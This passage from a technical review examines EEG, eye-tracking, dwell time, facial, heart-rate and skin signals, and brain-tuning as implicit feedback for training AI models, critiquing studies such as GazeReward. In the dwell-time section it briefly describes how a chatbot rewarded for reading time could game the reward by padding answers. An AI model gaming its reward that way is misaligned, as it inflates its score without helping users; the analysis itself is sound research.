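None of these studies tested whether EEG still helps once the person has stated a preference. An experiment could test this by recording an immediate choice and a considered one. Participants would ask questions that matter to them, read two chatbot answers while wearing an EEG cap, choose one, and rate their confidence. A week later, after checking the facts or trying the advice, they would choose again without a reminder of their first choice. The researchers would use the later choice as a proxy for the real preference and try to predict it from the following information.

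| Information given to the predictor | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Score from a strong reward model, first choice, confidence, time taken to choose | How much is known without a brain recording |
| The same, plus the person's EEG | Whether EEG adds anything |
| The same, plus EEG from another pair in the same session | Whether any gain comes from the content of the recording |
| The same, plus an immediate second answer instead of EEG | Whether asking again is better value |

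The baseline has to include raters' confidence and response time, because EEG might help only by detecting hesitation, which raters can report without it. Researchers should also test the predictor on people and questions not in its training data.

The experiment need not be very large. Suppose EEG corrects 4% of the baseline's predictions and turns 2% from right to wrong, a net gain of two points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, researchers need about 68 cases in which the two predictors differ. These are 6% of all judgements, so the test requires about 1,140 judgements, or 57 from each of 20 people. A real study would need more, because one person's judgements are not independent and the decoder needs its own training data.

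The considered choice is an imperfect standard because people may remember their first choice and stick to it, which would hide any doubt the EEG had detected. For some questions, the outcome provides a firmer standard. The nervous presenter, for instance, could follow one answer's advice and report afterwards whether it helped.

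## Eye movements and reading time as implicit reward

Eye tracking doesn't require an electrode cap or brain scanner, and psychologists have studied eye movements in reading for decades. Gaze gives a measurement for each word, whereas a choice between two answers gives one label for the whole text. Several groups have therefore tried using gaze as implicit feedback for language models. However, the largest gains they report come from gaze patterns predicted by software, which limits what those gains show about gaze recorded from real readers.

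### What the measures are

When people read, their eyes rest on a word for a fraction of a second (a fixation), jump to another, and sometimes jump back (a regression). Suppose someone reading "The drug cured nobody in the trial" looks at "nobody" for 220 milliseconds, goes back to "cured" for 180, returns to "nobody" for 250, and then moves on. The table gives the usual measures for "nobody", as defined by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues.

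| Measure | Definition | Value for "nobody" |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | Length of the first rest on the word | 220 ms |
| Number of fixations | How many times the eyes rest on the word | 2 |
| Total reading time | All rests on the word added together | 470 ms |
| Go-past time | Time from first reaching the word until the eyes move past it to the right, including time spent looking back | 650 ms |

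Early and late eye-movement measures respond to different problems in a text. *AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, Reich and Jäger, 2025) reviews studies in which a grammatical error, such as a verb that does not agree with its subject, lengthened the first fixation and made readers quickly look back. A sentence that was grammatical but made little sense mostly affected go-past time and total reading time. Severe errors disrupted reading immediately, while mild errors had a later and smaller effect.

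Readers also slow down at words they did not expect. Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, build on surprisal theory, which holds that the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal:

$$s(w) = -\log_2 p(w \mid \text{context}).$$

A word the reader considers 50% likely has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. Readers also spend more time on long words and rare ones.

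### Interest, difficulty and confusion

Reading time can increase without the reader liking or disliking the text. Someone may linger on a sentence because it is fascinating, because it is badly written, or because it contradicts the one before, and an eye tracker could record the same time in each case. To use reading time as a reward, a developer would have to decide whether a long time counts for or against an answer.

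The best evidence on chatbot answers comes from Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*. They recorded the eye movements of 24 people, all with at least a master's degree, as they read answers to a total of 360 prompts. The answers came from OASST1, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. Each participant judged two answers to each of 30 prompts, reading and rating them one at a time before choosing the better one.

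Rejected answers had a longer average total reading time per word, by 0.20 standard deviations. Their first fixations were also longer, by 0.18, and their words received more fixations, by 0.17. These effects are small. If the differences between paired answers follow a bell curve, the rejected answer had the longer reading time in about 58% of the 326 pairs. A signal with that accuracy removes about 0.02 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about a preference, and part of that information is already available from the text.

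Preferred answers had lower reading times per word, which suggests that long reading times mostly reflected difficulty or confusion. But preferred answers were also longer, and people may skim long answers whether or not they like them, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. It may also understate what gaze can show, because Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used the preference labels from the original dataset rather than the choices of the people whose eyes they tracked. If a reader disagreed with a label, their gaze would count as evidence against the signal even if it matched their own preference.

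*Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) links eye movements to which of two AI-generated images people preferred and how confident they were. A long look may be a clearer sign of interest with pictures than with text, because the viewer isn't working through a difficult sentence.

### Training on recorded gaze

The most direct way to use gaze is to turn it into preference pairs. *The Pupil Becomes the Master* (Kiegeland, Reich and colleagues, 2024) uses such pairs to train a language model with DPO to control the sentiment of its text, and concludes that eye-tracking feedback can be a valuable signal for tuning language models. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues object that the method is specific to one task and dataset, and that its rules for ranking texts often leave much of the gaze information unused. As in the EEG work on film reviews, a model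 can learn to write positive sentences without learning which sentences a reader would prefer.

Bondar and colleagues avoided having to decide what a long reading time means. Their task was to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the explicit labels determined which sentence was better. Gaze only adjusted how strongly the model should distinguish the two. They used 153 sentence pairs and recordings from 38 people, and added a term to the DPO loss:

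$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha \cos(h_1, h_0)\,\lVert g_1 - g_0 \rVert.$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_0$ are the model's internal representations of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentence, and $g_1$ and $g_0$ are lists of gaze measures for people who read them. The cosine is close to 1 when the model represents the sentences almost identically. If the cosine is 0.9, the extra term before weighting is 1.8 when the gaze measures differ by 2, and 0.09 when they differ by 0.1. Training therefore pushes hardest to separate the representations of sentences that people read differently.

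Bondar and colleagues report that adding the gaze term improved sentence classification. The gaze difference is a rough measure, though, because each participant saw only one version of each sentence, so the two lists of measures always came from different people. A slow reader paired with a fast one would produce a large difference even if both found the sentences equally easy.

Kiegeland and colleagues tried something further from preferences in *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*. They fine-tuned a language model so that its surprisal would predict reading times more accurately. For each word, a simple equation predicted the reading time from the word's surprisal, length and rarity:

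$$\hat{t}(w) = b_0 + b_1\, s(w) + b_2\, \text{length}(w) + b_3\, \text{rarity}(w).$$

For any given language model, there was a set of weights $b$ that best fit the recorded reading times. The reward was the negative of the prediction error that remained with those weights. The model could increase its reward only by changing the probabilities it gave to words, so that the words it gave low probability were the ones that slowed readers down.

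They did this with three sizes of GPT-2 and three collections of reading data. The contribution of surprisal to predicting reading times rose by 2% to 81% at its peak. As the fit improved, the models became worse at predicting the next word in ordinary text and slightly worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the text they wrote became more repetitive. A penalty for drifting from the original model reduced both the damage and the gain in fit.

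Earlier work explains part of this. Large language models predict some words better than people do, especially rare nouns such as names, so a model can match readers' surprise only by losing some of that knowledge. The experiment gives little evidence about preferences, but it points to a problem with the training target, since matching how people read can mean copying the limits of what they know.

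### GazeReward

In GazeReward, described earlier, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues gave a reward model predicted gaze alongside the text. They took preference pairs from two datasets. For OASST1, they used the two most different answers to each prompt. For HelpSteer2, which rates qualities such as correctness and verbosity separately, they treated the answer with the higher helpfulness rating as preferred. This gave 6,567 and 5,938 training pairs, respectively.

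A gaze predictor then takes the prompt and answer and estimates how long a person would look at each word. The experiment tested two predictors, one that estimates only total reading time and one that estimates all the measures in the table above plus the share of readers who look at the word. Both were trained on existing eye-tracking data and stayed fixed during the experiment. According to the OASST-ETC paper, the second predictor was trained on about 800 sentences averaging under 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), which differ greatly in length and style from a chatbot's answers.

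The reward model represents each token as a list of numbers. A small network converts the gaze estimates into lists of the same length, which the system either places in front of the token lists or adds to them. Training uses the usual loss and updates only the reward model and the small network.

The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred answer higher, first with text only and then with the best gaze variant. The models in the third row were trained on OASST1 and tested on RewardBench, a separate benchmark for reward models.

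| Test set | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | 65.5 → 71.5 | 65.9 → 70.2 | 66.3 → 71.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 53.3 → 62.4 | 54.7 → 62.3 | 54.1 → 58.7 |
| RewardBench | 50.9 → 58.5 | 46.9 → 58.4 | 41.2 → 60.5 |

The reported gain of over 10% is relative. Gaze raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points on OASST1 and 5 to 9 on HelpSteer2. Choosing the best variant for each model makes the gains look larger, but all 30 combinations of model, dataset and variant in the first two rows beat their baseline. The test sets had only 416 and 364 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of 2 to 3 points from the choice of test questions alone.

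The RewardBench gains are less impressive than they look because the Mistral baseline was worse than guessing. It scored 41.2%, so reversing all its answers would give 58.8%. The gaze version scored 60.5%, which the paper reports as a 47% relative improvement. The HelpSteer2 baselines were only a little above guessing. GazeReward clearly improved weak reward models, but these results don't show whether it would improve a strong one.

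The comparison also has only one control, a reward model with no extra input. Controls using noise or mismatched gaze would have shown whether the content of the predictions mattered, as they did for EEG.

### Spreading the reward over the words of an answer

The single score that an answer receives in ordinary RLHF gives no indication of which words earned it. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, used predicted gaze to divide the score among the tokens. If the answer has a reward $R$ and token $i$ has a predicted total reading time $t_i$, its share is

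$$r_i = R\,\frac{e^{t_i}}{\sum_j e^{t_j}}.$$

If three tokens have reading times of 0, 1 and 2 units, their shares are 9%, 24% and 67%. GazeReward's reward model was also tested in full reinforcement learning, which had not been done before. A reward model not used in the training scored the results. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Method | Steps to converge, LLaMA | Final score, LLaMA | Steps to converge, Mistral | Final score, Mistral |
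|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 41.4 | 1.09 | 53.4 | 1.21 |
| Reward model with gaze input | 28.3 | 1.19 | 29.2 | 1.10 |
| Reward shared out by gaze | 22.3 | 1.22 | 30.6 | 1.16 |

Both gaze methods reached their final level in roughly half to two thirds of the training steps needed without gaze. The differences in final score are within the variation between runs, so gaze reduced computing time without noticeably improving the final model. With another reinforcement learning algorithm, training was about 1.3 times as fast. No people judged the final models' answers.

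Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the method is faster because it gives more reward to informative words. In their analysis, the average predicted gaze score was 0.27 for verbs and 0.23 for nouns, compared with 0.04 for words like "the" and 0.01 for "to". But if those scores go directly into the formula, a verb receives only about 1.3 times the reward of "to", because the exponential hardly separates such close numbers. The shares therefore depend heavily on the units of $t$. The gain may come mostly from giving every token some reward, whatever the pattern. Training was also faster with an earlier method that divided the reward according to the reward model's own attention, with no connection to human readers, but the experiment did not include that method.

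Gaze can also assign reward to the wrong part of an answer. Numbers scored 0.04, about a fifth of the score for nouns. If an answer is wrong because of a single digit in a medicine dose, most of the penalty goes to the words around that digit.

### Spreading the gaze itself

Readers take in more than the word they are looking at. In English, they pick up useful information from about 3 or 4 letters to the left of the point of fixation and 14 or 15 to the right. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, added this to GazeReward by spreading each token's predicted reading time over its neighbours. The weight given to a token $d$ places away is

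$$k(d) = e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

with one value of $\sigma$ for tokens to the left and another for those to the right. The system rescales the weights so that the total reading time stays the same, and learns both values while the reward model trains. In one set of runs, they settled at 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right. A token two places to the right then has a weight of 0.85, and one two places to the left has 0.04.

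On OASST1, GazeReward scored 74.8% on average with spreading and 69.2% without it. Spreading also raised accuracy from 59.5% to 62.6% on HelpSteer2 and from 65.7% to 74.2% on UltraFeedback, a larger dataset. When the system added the gaze numbers to the text's numbers instead of placing them in front, spreading raised accuracy on OASST1 by less than 2 points.

Over six runs with different random starting points, the GazeReward baseline had a standard deviation of 4.9 points on OASST1, almost as large as the gain from spreading. With spreading, the standard deviation was only 1.3 points, so part of the benefit is more reliable training. The original GazeReward paper reported nearly the same average for this variant, 69.3%, but a standard deviation of only 0.6 points over three runs. Lee and colleagues changed some settings, such as the maximum text length, which might explain some of the difference.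 If the true standard deviation is closer to 4.9 points, an average over three runs could easily be off by almost 3 points, most of the 3.8 points that this variant originally gained over text alone.

The resemblance to human reading contributed little to the result. A symmetric spread, with one learned value for both sides, scored 74.2%, and on HelpSteer2 the learned spread reached further to the left than to the right. Lee and colleagues compared their models only with other gaze-based models, so their tables do not show how much the whole system gains over text alone.

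### Why predicted gaze adds no information about the rater

A rater's actual eye movements might contain something that the text does not, such as a hesitation over a claim they doubted. Predicted gaze cannot, for the same reason as the predicted brain signals in Donoso's proposal: the software calculates it from the text. With $P$ for the person's preference, $T$ for the text and $G$ for the predicted gaze,

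$$I(P; G \mid T) = 0, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad I(P; T, G) = I(P; T).$$

According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no calculation on a piece of data can increase the information it contains about something else. If an ideal predictor could identify a rater's preferred answer 76% of the time from the text, adding gaze predicted from that text would not improve its accuracy. When two raters disagree about an answer, the software predicts the same gaze for both.

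The theorem concerns an ideal predictor, and GazeReward's reward models, trained on only about 6,000 pairs, were far from ideal. A gaze predictor's estimates of which words tend to hold people's attention could help them learn useful features that would otherwise take many more examples. This kind of built-in preference for some solutions over others is called an inductive bias, and it is most useful when data are scarce.

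Several results fit this account. On GazeReward's own test sets, the two Llama models gained more on HelpSteer2, where their baselines were weak, than on OASST1. *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Language Models with Gaze Supervision* (2024) reports that a gaze module used only during training improved language models on a standard set of language tasks more than ordinary fine-tuning did. Those models received no gaze data during testing, so the gaze must have changed what they learned. The clearest support is that blurring the predicted reading times raised accuracy on OASST1 by 5.6 points, even though blurring is also just a calculation on the text and cannot add information. Gains of this size can evidently come from presenting the same information in a form that is easier to learn from.

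Kiegeland and colleagues tuned language models on reading times but did not find the improvement on ordinary language tasks that others had reported. Language models may already have some of the information that reading times provide. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that attention in several language models correlates with how long people look at each word, and that training on human preferences did not consistently strengthen the correlation.

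If predicted gaze is only a helpful bias, simpler ones might work as well. Word length, word frequency and surprisal explain much of reading time, and a program can calculate all three without eye-tracking data. Giving a reward model these numbers instead of gaze would show whether gaze adds anything beyond them. Another test is to vary the size of the training set. The benefit of a bias should shrink as the reward model sees more pairs, while information found only in the rater's eye movements would remain useful however many pairs there were.

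The OASST-ETC recordings would allow a comparison like the one proposed earlier for EEG, but with a different control. Three people read prompts from each group and often saw the same answers, so researchers could replace one reader's gaze data with that of another who read the same pair. If the other person's gaze predicted the reader's choice just as well, the signal would reflect the answers rather than the reader. The 24 participants made about 720 choices, probably too few to detect a gain of one or two points.

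### What happened with dwell time

Search engines and recommendation systems have used a cruder measure of attention for much longer: dwell time, or how long a person stays on a page after clicking on it. Unlike predicted gaze, dwell time comes from the actual user, so it can add information about that person. A common rule of thumb in search is that a visit of at least 30 seconds suggests satisfaction.

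Dwell time is ambiguous in the same way. Someone looking up the height of a mountain may leave satisfied after three seconds, while someone looking for the button that cancels a subscription may stay for five minutes and leave angry.

Video platforms have gone further and optimised for attention. In 2012, YouTube began to favour watch time over clicks in its rankings, because creators had learned to attract clicks with misleading titles and thumbnails. It later added viewer satisfaction surveys, because people can spend a long time on videos they do not value, and creators had learned to increase watch time without making better videos.

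A chatbot rewarded for longer reading times could raise its reward in similar ways. If people read at 250 milliseconds per word, a 100-word answer takes 25 seconds. Padding it to 150 words raises the time to 37.5 seconds and the reward by half, with nothing useful added. Dividing reading time by word count removes that incentive but rewards rare words and tangled sentences, which take longer per word. Rewarding short reading times instead, as the OASST-ETC results might suggest, would favour text that people expect. A chatbot could then lose reward for correcting a common mistake, as it could with error-related potentials.

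GazeReward is less exposed to this problem because explicit labels determine how the reward model uses the gaze input. People can also control where they look, so a user who knew that the system rewarded attention could deliberately influence it. In Galliamov and colleagues' experiments, training against the gaze-based reward model did not lower the separate reward model's score by more than the variation between runs. But their plots cover at most 200 training steps, and the separate model scored only text, so it might have had the same weaknesses as the gaze-based model.

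## Facial expressions, heart rate and skin responses as reward

Gaze mostly shows where a person's attention is, whereas the heart, skin and face react to what happens. Experimenters have turned these reactions into rewards for a driving agent, a drawing program, a game agent and a chatbot. A webcam or a sensor on one finger can record them, and people produce them without effort. But very different experiences can produce the same reaction, which makes these signals difficult to use as rewards.

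### A driving agent that learned from people's pulses

Fear diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, so an optical sensor on the fingertip records a smaller wave with each heartbeat. *Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) used the height of this wave as a sign of danger. Four licensed drivers each steered a simulated car through a maze of walls and ramps for about 20 minutes. In one recording, the wave began to shrink before the driver hit a wall. A reward based on the pulse can therefore signal danger to an agent earlier than a penalty for crashing.

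McDuff and Kapoor scaled the wave height to run from 0 to 1 and trained a neural network to predict it from the image the driver saw. The agent then learned without anyone wearing a sensor. Its reward combined the task's own reward $r$ with the predicted wave height $\tilde{r}$:

$$\hat{r} = \lambda r + (1-\lambda)\,\tilde{r}.$$

Suppose driving fast through a gap earns 0.8 for speed and has a predicted wave height of 0.2, while driving slowly earns 0.5 and has a predicted wave height of 0.7. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the slow drive scores higher, 0.65 to 0.35. The fast drive scores higher only when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.625.

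The agent had three tasks: to keep its speed high, to get far from the start, and to reach a goal. Averaged over ten training runs, agents with a suitable mix of the two rewards learned all three faster than an agent with the task reward alone. The paper gives learning curves, not a single figure for the gain. Middle values of $\lambda$, such as 0.25, worked best. With low values, the agent stayed safe by hardly moving. McDuff and Kapoor also tried $\lambda = 1 - 1/N$ in episode $N$, so that the pulse supplied the whole reward in the first episode and about 1% by the 95th. This agent avoided crashes for longer than one with a fixed weight, because it learned caution first.

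The predicted wave height is positive at every step, like the graded EEG reward for the robot arm. It therefore rewards the agent for lasting longer, which could teach caution regardless of how the drivers' pulses changed. McDuff and Kapoor partly addressed this by comparing the pulse reward with a reward of $1 - e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall. The agent with the pulse reward did better, even though the distance reward is also positive at every step.

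The network that predicted the pulse is a weaker point. The main results used one driver's model, which had a typical error of 0.189, compared with 0.339 for random guesses. If those guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 would have given an error of about 0.18, slightly lower than the network's. By the same calculation, two other drivers' models clearly beat a constant guess, and McDuff and Kapoor report that using the other drivers' models gave results similar to the main ones.

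### Drawings that make people smile

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, used facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a program that turns a latent vector into a simple drawing, such as a cat or a crab. In a pilot study, seven people rated 30 sketches while software measured their expressions through a webcam. Ratings rose with contentment (a correlation of 0.58) and amusement (0.55), and fell with concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41). With only 30 sketches, the true correlation behind a measured 0.58 could plausibly be between about 0.3 and 0.8.

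Jaques and colleagues then recorded 28 people looking at 334 sketches. One network learned to estimate the viewer's expression from the sketch's latent vector, and a second learned to alter vectors so that the estimate improved. The altered program drew cats with larger, smiling faces and whiskers. In a test with 76 people, its sketches evoked more amusement and less sadness than the original program's. The difference in amusement was about 0.2 standard deviations, assuming each program supplied half of the sketches. In a second test, 79 people compared pairs of sketches and chose the altered program's 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times. This 62% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.47 between Bradley-Terry scores.

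The second test is good evidence that the method worked, because it relied on people's deliberate choices rather than more smiles. It doesn't show that facial expressions work better than ratings, since Jaques and colleagues did not train a version on ratings of the same sketches. They also found that expressions could be misleading. Some people smiled at the idea of an AI drawing pictures or at their own face on the screen, and one smiled broadly at a scribble. Expressions of sadness also increased as people saw more sketches.

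### Learning a task from the faces of observers

The people in these two experiments reacted to a road or a picture. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead studied people watching an agent at work, and did not tell them that it might learn from their faces. Seventeen people watched a bus move around a grid. The bus earned 6 for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the bus's earnings, so they had a reason to care.

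Before training any software, the six researchers themselves watched the observers' faces next to a disguised version of the game and ranked the three objects from best to worst. The score was Kendall's $\tau$, which for three objects is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by three. They averaged 0.21, or about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The best researcher scored 0.57, or about 78%.

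Cui and colleagues then trained a network to estimate the reward from facial movements and head motion over a short period around each event. The network never saw the game. To rank the objects, the system combined its estimates over a whole episode:

$$P(m \mid q, x) \propto P(q \mid x, m)\,P(m),$$

where $m$ is a possible ranking, $q$ is the events and $x$ is the reactions to them. On episodes that Cui and colleagues had held back from training, the network ranked the objects significantly better than chance (p = 0.002, or 0.02 without hand-labelled gestures in the training data).

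They also tested it live with ten new people, one episode each. The bus earned more than a randomly moving one in nine of the ten sessions. In seven sessions, the system ended up favouring a ranking that leads to the best driving. If only the two rankings with the passenger first do that, guessing would succeed in about three sessions out of ten. The network also transferred to a robot sorting cans into a recycling bin. Its ranking of eight recorded attempts, averaged over the observers, had a $\tau$ of 0.70 with the true ranking. However, these observers had also watched the bus, and their pay again depended on the agent's success, so the test changed only the task.

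### Chatbots and voice models

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, used faces to train a chatbot. Their data came from 1,656 recorded video conversations between people, about half an hour long on average, after which the participants rated how positive they had felt. To divide this rating among the remarks, Lee and colleagues trained a reward model that scores each one, with two goals:

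$$\mathcal{L} = w\Big(R - \sum_t r_t\Big)^2 + (1-w)\,\overline{(f_t - r_t)^2}.$$

The scores $r_t$ should add up to the rating $R$, and each should be close to $f_t$, which is 1 if the listener's face looked positive after the remark and 0 otherwise. The bar denotes an average over remarks. The reward model takes only text as input, so it doesn't need a camera after training.

Lee and colleagues used several such reward models to train Llama 2, an open language model, and had 300 online workers judge the replies. The table covers some of the eight criteria and shows the percentage of replies that met each one.

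| Reward | Positive | Would use again | Interesting | Specific | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 2) | 27 | 28 | 24 | 77 | 80 |
| Faces only | 25 | 26 | 19 | 68 | 90 |
| Rating only | 16 | 11 | 18 | 69 | 69 |
| Rating and faces | 44 | 42 | 38 | 80 | 81 |

Training on faces alone made the model worse than the original on five of the eight criteria, and training on the rating alone made it worse on all eight. Training on both beat the original on all eight, though only by a fraction of a point on sensibleness. Lee and colleagues trained each model only once, and the 44% for positivity has a standard deviation of 12 points. It is also unclear why the faces helped. With the rating alone, the reward model gave nearly the same score to every remark, and the face term may have helped by making the scores vary. Training with the faces shuffled between remarks would show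 whether it mattered which face went with which remark.

Two voice systems from 2026 include emotion in the reward without measuring any listener's reaction. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) builds preference pairs by favouring the reply whose emotional tone is closest to a human recording. *EchoChat* (2026) uses a reward model that scores a spoken reply for empathy and for whether its tone suits the emotion inferred from the user's voice. Neither reward changes if the user finds the sympathetic tone irritating. Hume AI, which sells voice models, states in *Emotional intelligence is a training time property not a prompt* that it uses the same human-labelled data to evaluate models and to reward them. A mistake in those labels would then distort the training, and the evaluation would not detect it.

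### Whether bodily responses identify emotions

Rewarding happiness or penalising fear requires recognising those emotions. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* describes the fingerprints hypothesis, the idea in psychology that each emotion has its own diagnostic bodily pattern. A meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues did not confirm it, according to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*. Skin conductance and pupil size mainly track arousal, or how worked up a person is. Heart rate and facial muscle activity more closely track whether the feeling is pleasant.

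Some evidence does link particular emotions to bodily reactions. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* cites a review of 134 studies by Kreibig, which found that anger changes the body in a consistent direction, including a faster heart rate. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* found that some bodily states were more common during certain emotional film clips, although everyone saw the clips in the same order, which may have affected the result. Neither finding makes it safe to infer the emotion from the reaction. If a person is angry 5% of the time, and their heart speeds up in 80% of angry moments and 20% of other moments, then they would be angry in only about 17% of the moments when their heart speeds up. The rest would have other causes, such as fear, excitement or effort.

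Faces give more specific information than sweat, but any one person's expressions are only loosely linked to their feelings. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021), even actors did not make a standard face for each emotion. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, add that researchers have traditionally used posed faces, which are poor evidence of how people look when they feel something. The best evidence that faces are a useful signal comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a study of reactions to 2,185 videos in North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted the average feeling about each video well, but individuals varied widely, and many expressions were subtler in Japan.

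A person's face can be a poor guide to how they feel. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025), 32 people turned a knob to report their comfort while a simulated car drove itself. Their discomfort was greatest when the car drove aggressively and braked for a pedestrian. Of the 24 people whose faces the software could analyse, 15 showed no reaction at this point, and none showed mainly fear. Eight of the nine who did react looked mainly happy, perhaps from relief, so a system that rewarded smiles would have learned to brake late.

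Skin conductance did better, and it tracked the discomfort of people who were not in the model's training data. But predictions from the car's acceleration alone had a smaller average error on the 10-point comfort scale (1.33, compared with 1.66 for skin conductance), and using both gave 1.35. The comparison favours acceleration because the car moved in the same way in every run of a given style. The evidence on heart rate is mixed. In an experiment in *Defining, measuring, and modeling passenger's in-vehicle experience and acceptance of automated vehicles* (2023), assertive driving increased passengers' discomfort without significantly changing their heart rate.

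### Using a reaction without naming the emotion

Cui and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem. Their network links facial movements directly to the rewards in a game, without classifying a smile as joy, amusement or frustration. The method only requires that faces after good events differ, on average, from faces after bad ones, which researchers can check on recordings with known rewards. Likewise, the drivers' pulses need only differ between safe and dangerous scenes.

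The link may hold only in the situation where researchers measured it. Cui and colleagues' observers had money at stake and nothing else to watch. Someone working in a kitchen next to a robot may frown at a recipe, and the system would have to detect that the robot was not the cause. People may also change their expressions once they know a machine is learning from them.

The evidence best supports using these signals to warn of danger or strain. Arousal is then close to what the developer cares about, rises within seconds, and can be checked against crashes or reported discomfort. It can still be misleading, since a passenger may enjoy a fast bend, so it is better as a reason for the AI to slow down or ask than as the whole reward. Averaging reactions over many viewers also makes sense for drawings or jokes, where an immediate reaction is much of what the creator wants.

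Facial expressions, heart rate and skin responses are poorly suited to ranking two careful chatbot answers. Faces that stayed blank as a car bore down on a pedestrian are unlikely to react to text on a screen. Skin conductance lags by 1 to 4 seconds, so a reader could be reacting to any of about 12 words. It also doesn't show whether a reaction is positive or negative, so an alarming but correct warning about a medicine could look the same as an infuriating mistake. Even deliberate choices between good answers are hard to predict. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), a reward model that read the text predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time, and adding mouse movements and gaze raised this to 64%. Chang and colleagues mention facial expressions only as a possible future signal.

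A chatbot can instead offer a button. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples from Meta's chatbot, where users can mark an answer with a "Love" reaction. Few people press such buttons, which is the main argument for recording reactions they have anyway. But the person nervous about tomorrow's presentation will have a racing heart while reading either answer, so their heart rate doesn't show which one helped.

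## Fine-tuning models to match recorded brain activity

Brain-tuning trains an AI model until its internal features predict recorded brain activity better, so nobody has to judge the model's outputs. It has made some speech models more capable and some image classifiers slightly harder to fool, but researchers have hardly tested whether it makes models safer.

### The loss and the noise ceiling

An fMRI scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and gives one reading for each, typically every two seconds. Let $y_{t,v}$ be the reading from voxel $v$ at time $t$, $x_t$ the words or sounds of the preceding seconds, and $h_\theta(x_t)$ the AI model's internal features for them, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. If the encoding model's weights for that voxel are $w_v$, its total squared error is

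$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, w) = \sum_t \sum_v \big(y_{t,v} - w_v \cdot h_\theta(x_t)\big)^2.$$

Fitting only the regression weights shows how well an existing model matches the brain. Brain-tuning also changes the model's own parameters, $\theta$. If a voxel's recorded value is 0.8 and the prediction is 0.5, training adjusts both the regression weights and $\theta$ to reduce the 0.3 error. Researchers can then discard the regression weights and test the changed model on ordinary tasks.

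Even a perfect model could not predict the readings exactly, because the same story played twice to the same person produces two different recordings. The noise ceiling is the best score that noisy data allow. Suppose each reading is the sum of a response $s$, which the story evokes every time, and noise $n$, which changes each time. The share of the variation that a model could explain is

$$e = \frac{\text{Var}(s)}{\text{Var}(s) + \text{Var}(n)}.$$

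If the noise in two recordings is independent, $e$ equals the correlation between them, so researchers can estimate $e$ by repeating a story. A model that predicted $s$ perfectly would have a correlation of $\sqrt{e}$ with a single recording. With $e = 0.25$, the highest possible correlation is 0.5, so a model with a correlation of 0.3 reaches 60% of the maximum.

### Language and speech models

*Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe, 2019) describes an early test with a modern language model. The researchers tuned BERT, a language model from Google, on recordings of people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter book one word at a time. They recorded some readers with fMRI and others with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity and is about as fast as EEG. Tuning improved BERT's predictions of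 brain activity, mainly in language regions, for parts of the chapter it had not trained on. A version tuned on one reader also predicted other readers' activity better than the original did.

Tuning BERT on brain recordings barely changed its language skills. Schwartz and colleagues tested two tuned versions on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks. The version tuned on MEG and then on fMRI improved on 11 of 13 scores, but nine of these gains were half a point or less. The largest was 4.4 points on a test with only 277 questions, or about 12 more correct answers. The baseline scores came from a software library's published results, so differences in training could also explain gains of this size. Schwartz and colleagues claim only that tuning did not harm BERT's language skills.

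The clearest gains come from speech models, which take sound as input. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) tuned three models of about 90 million parameters: Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and the part of Whisper that processes sound. They used public fMRI recordings of eight people, who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories from a radio programme, and tuned a separate version of each model on each person's recordings. They kept only voxels with a noise ceiling above 0.4, which left 30,000 to 50,000 per person, most of them in regions that process the meaning of language and the rest in the auditory cortex.

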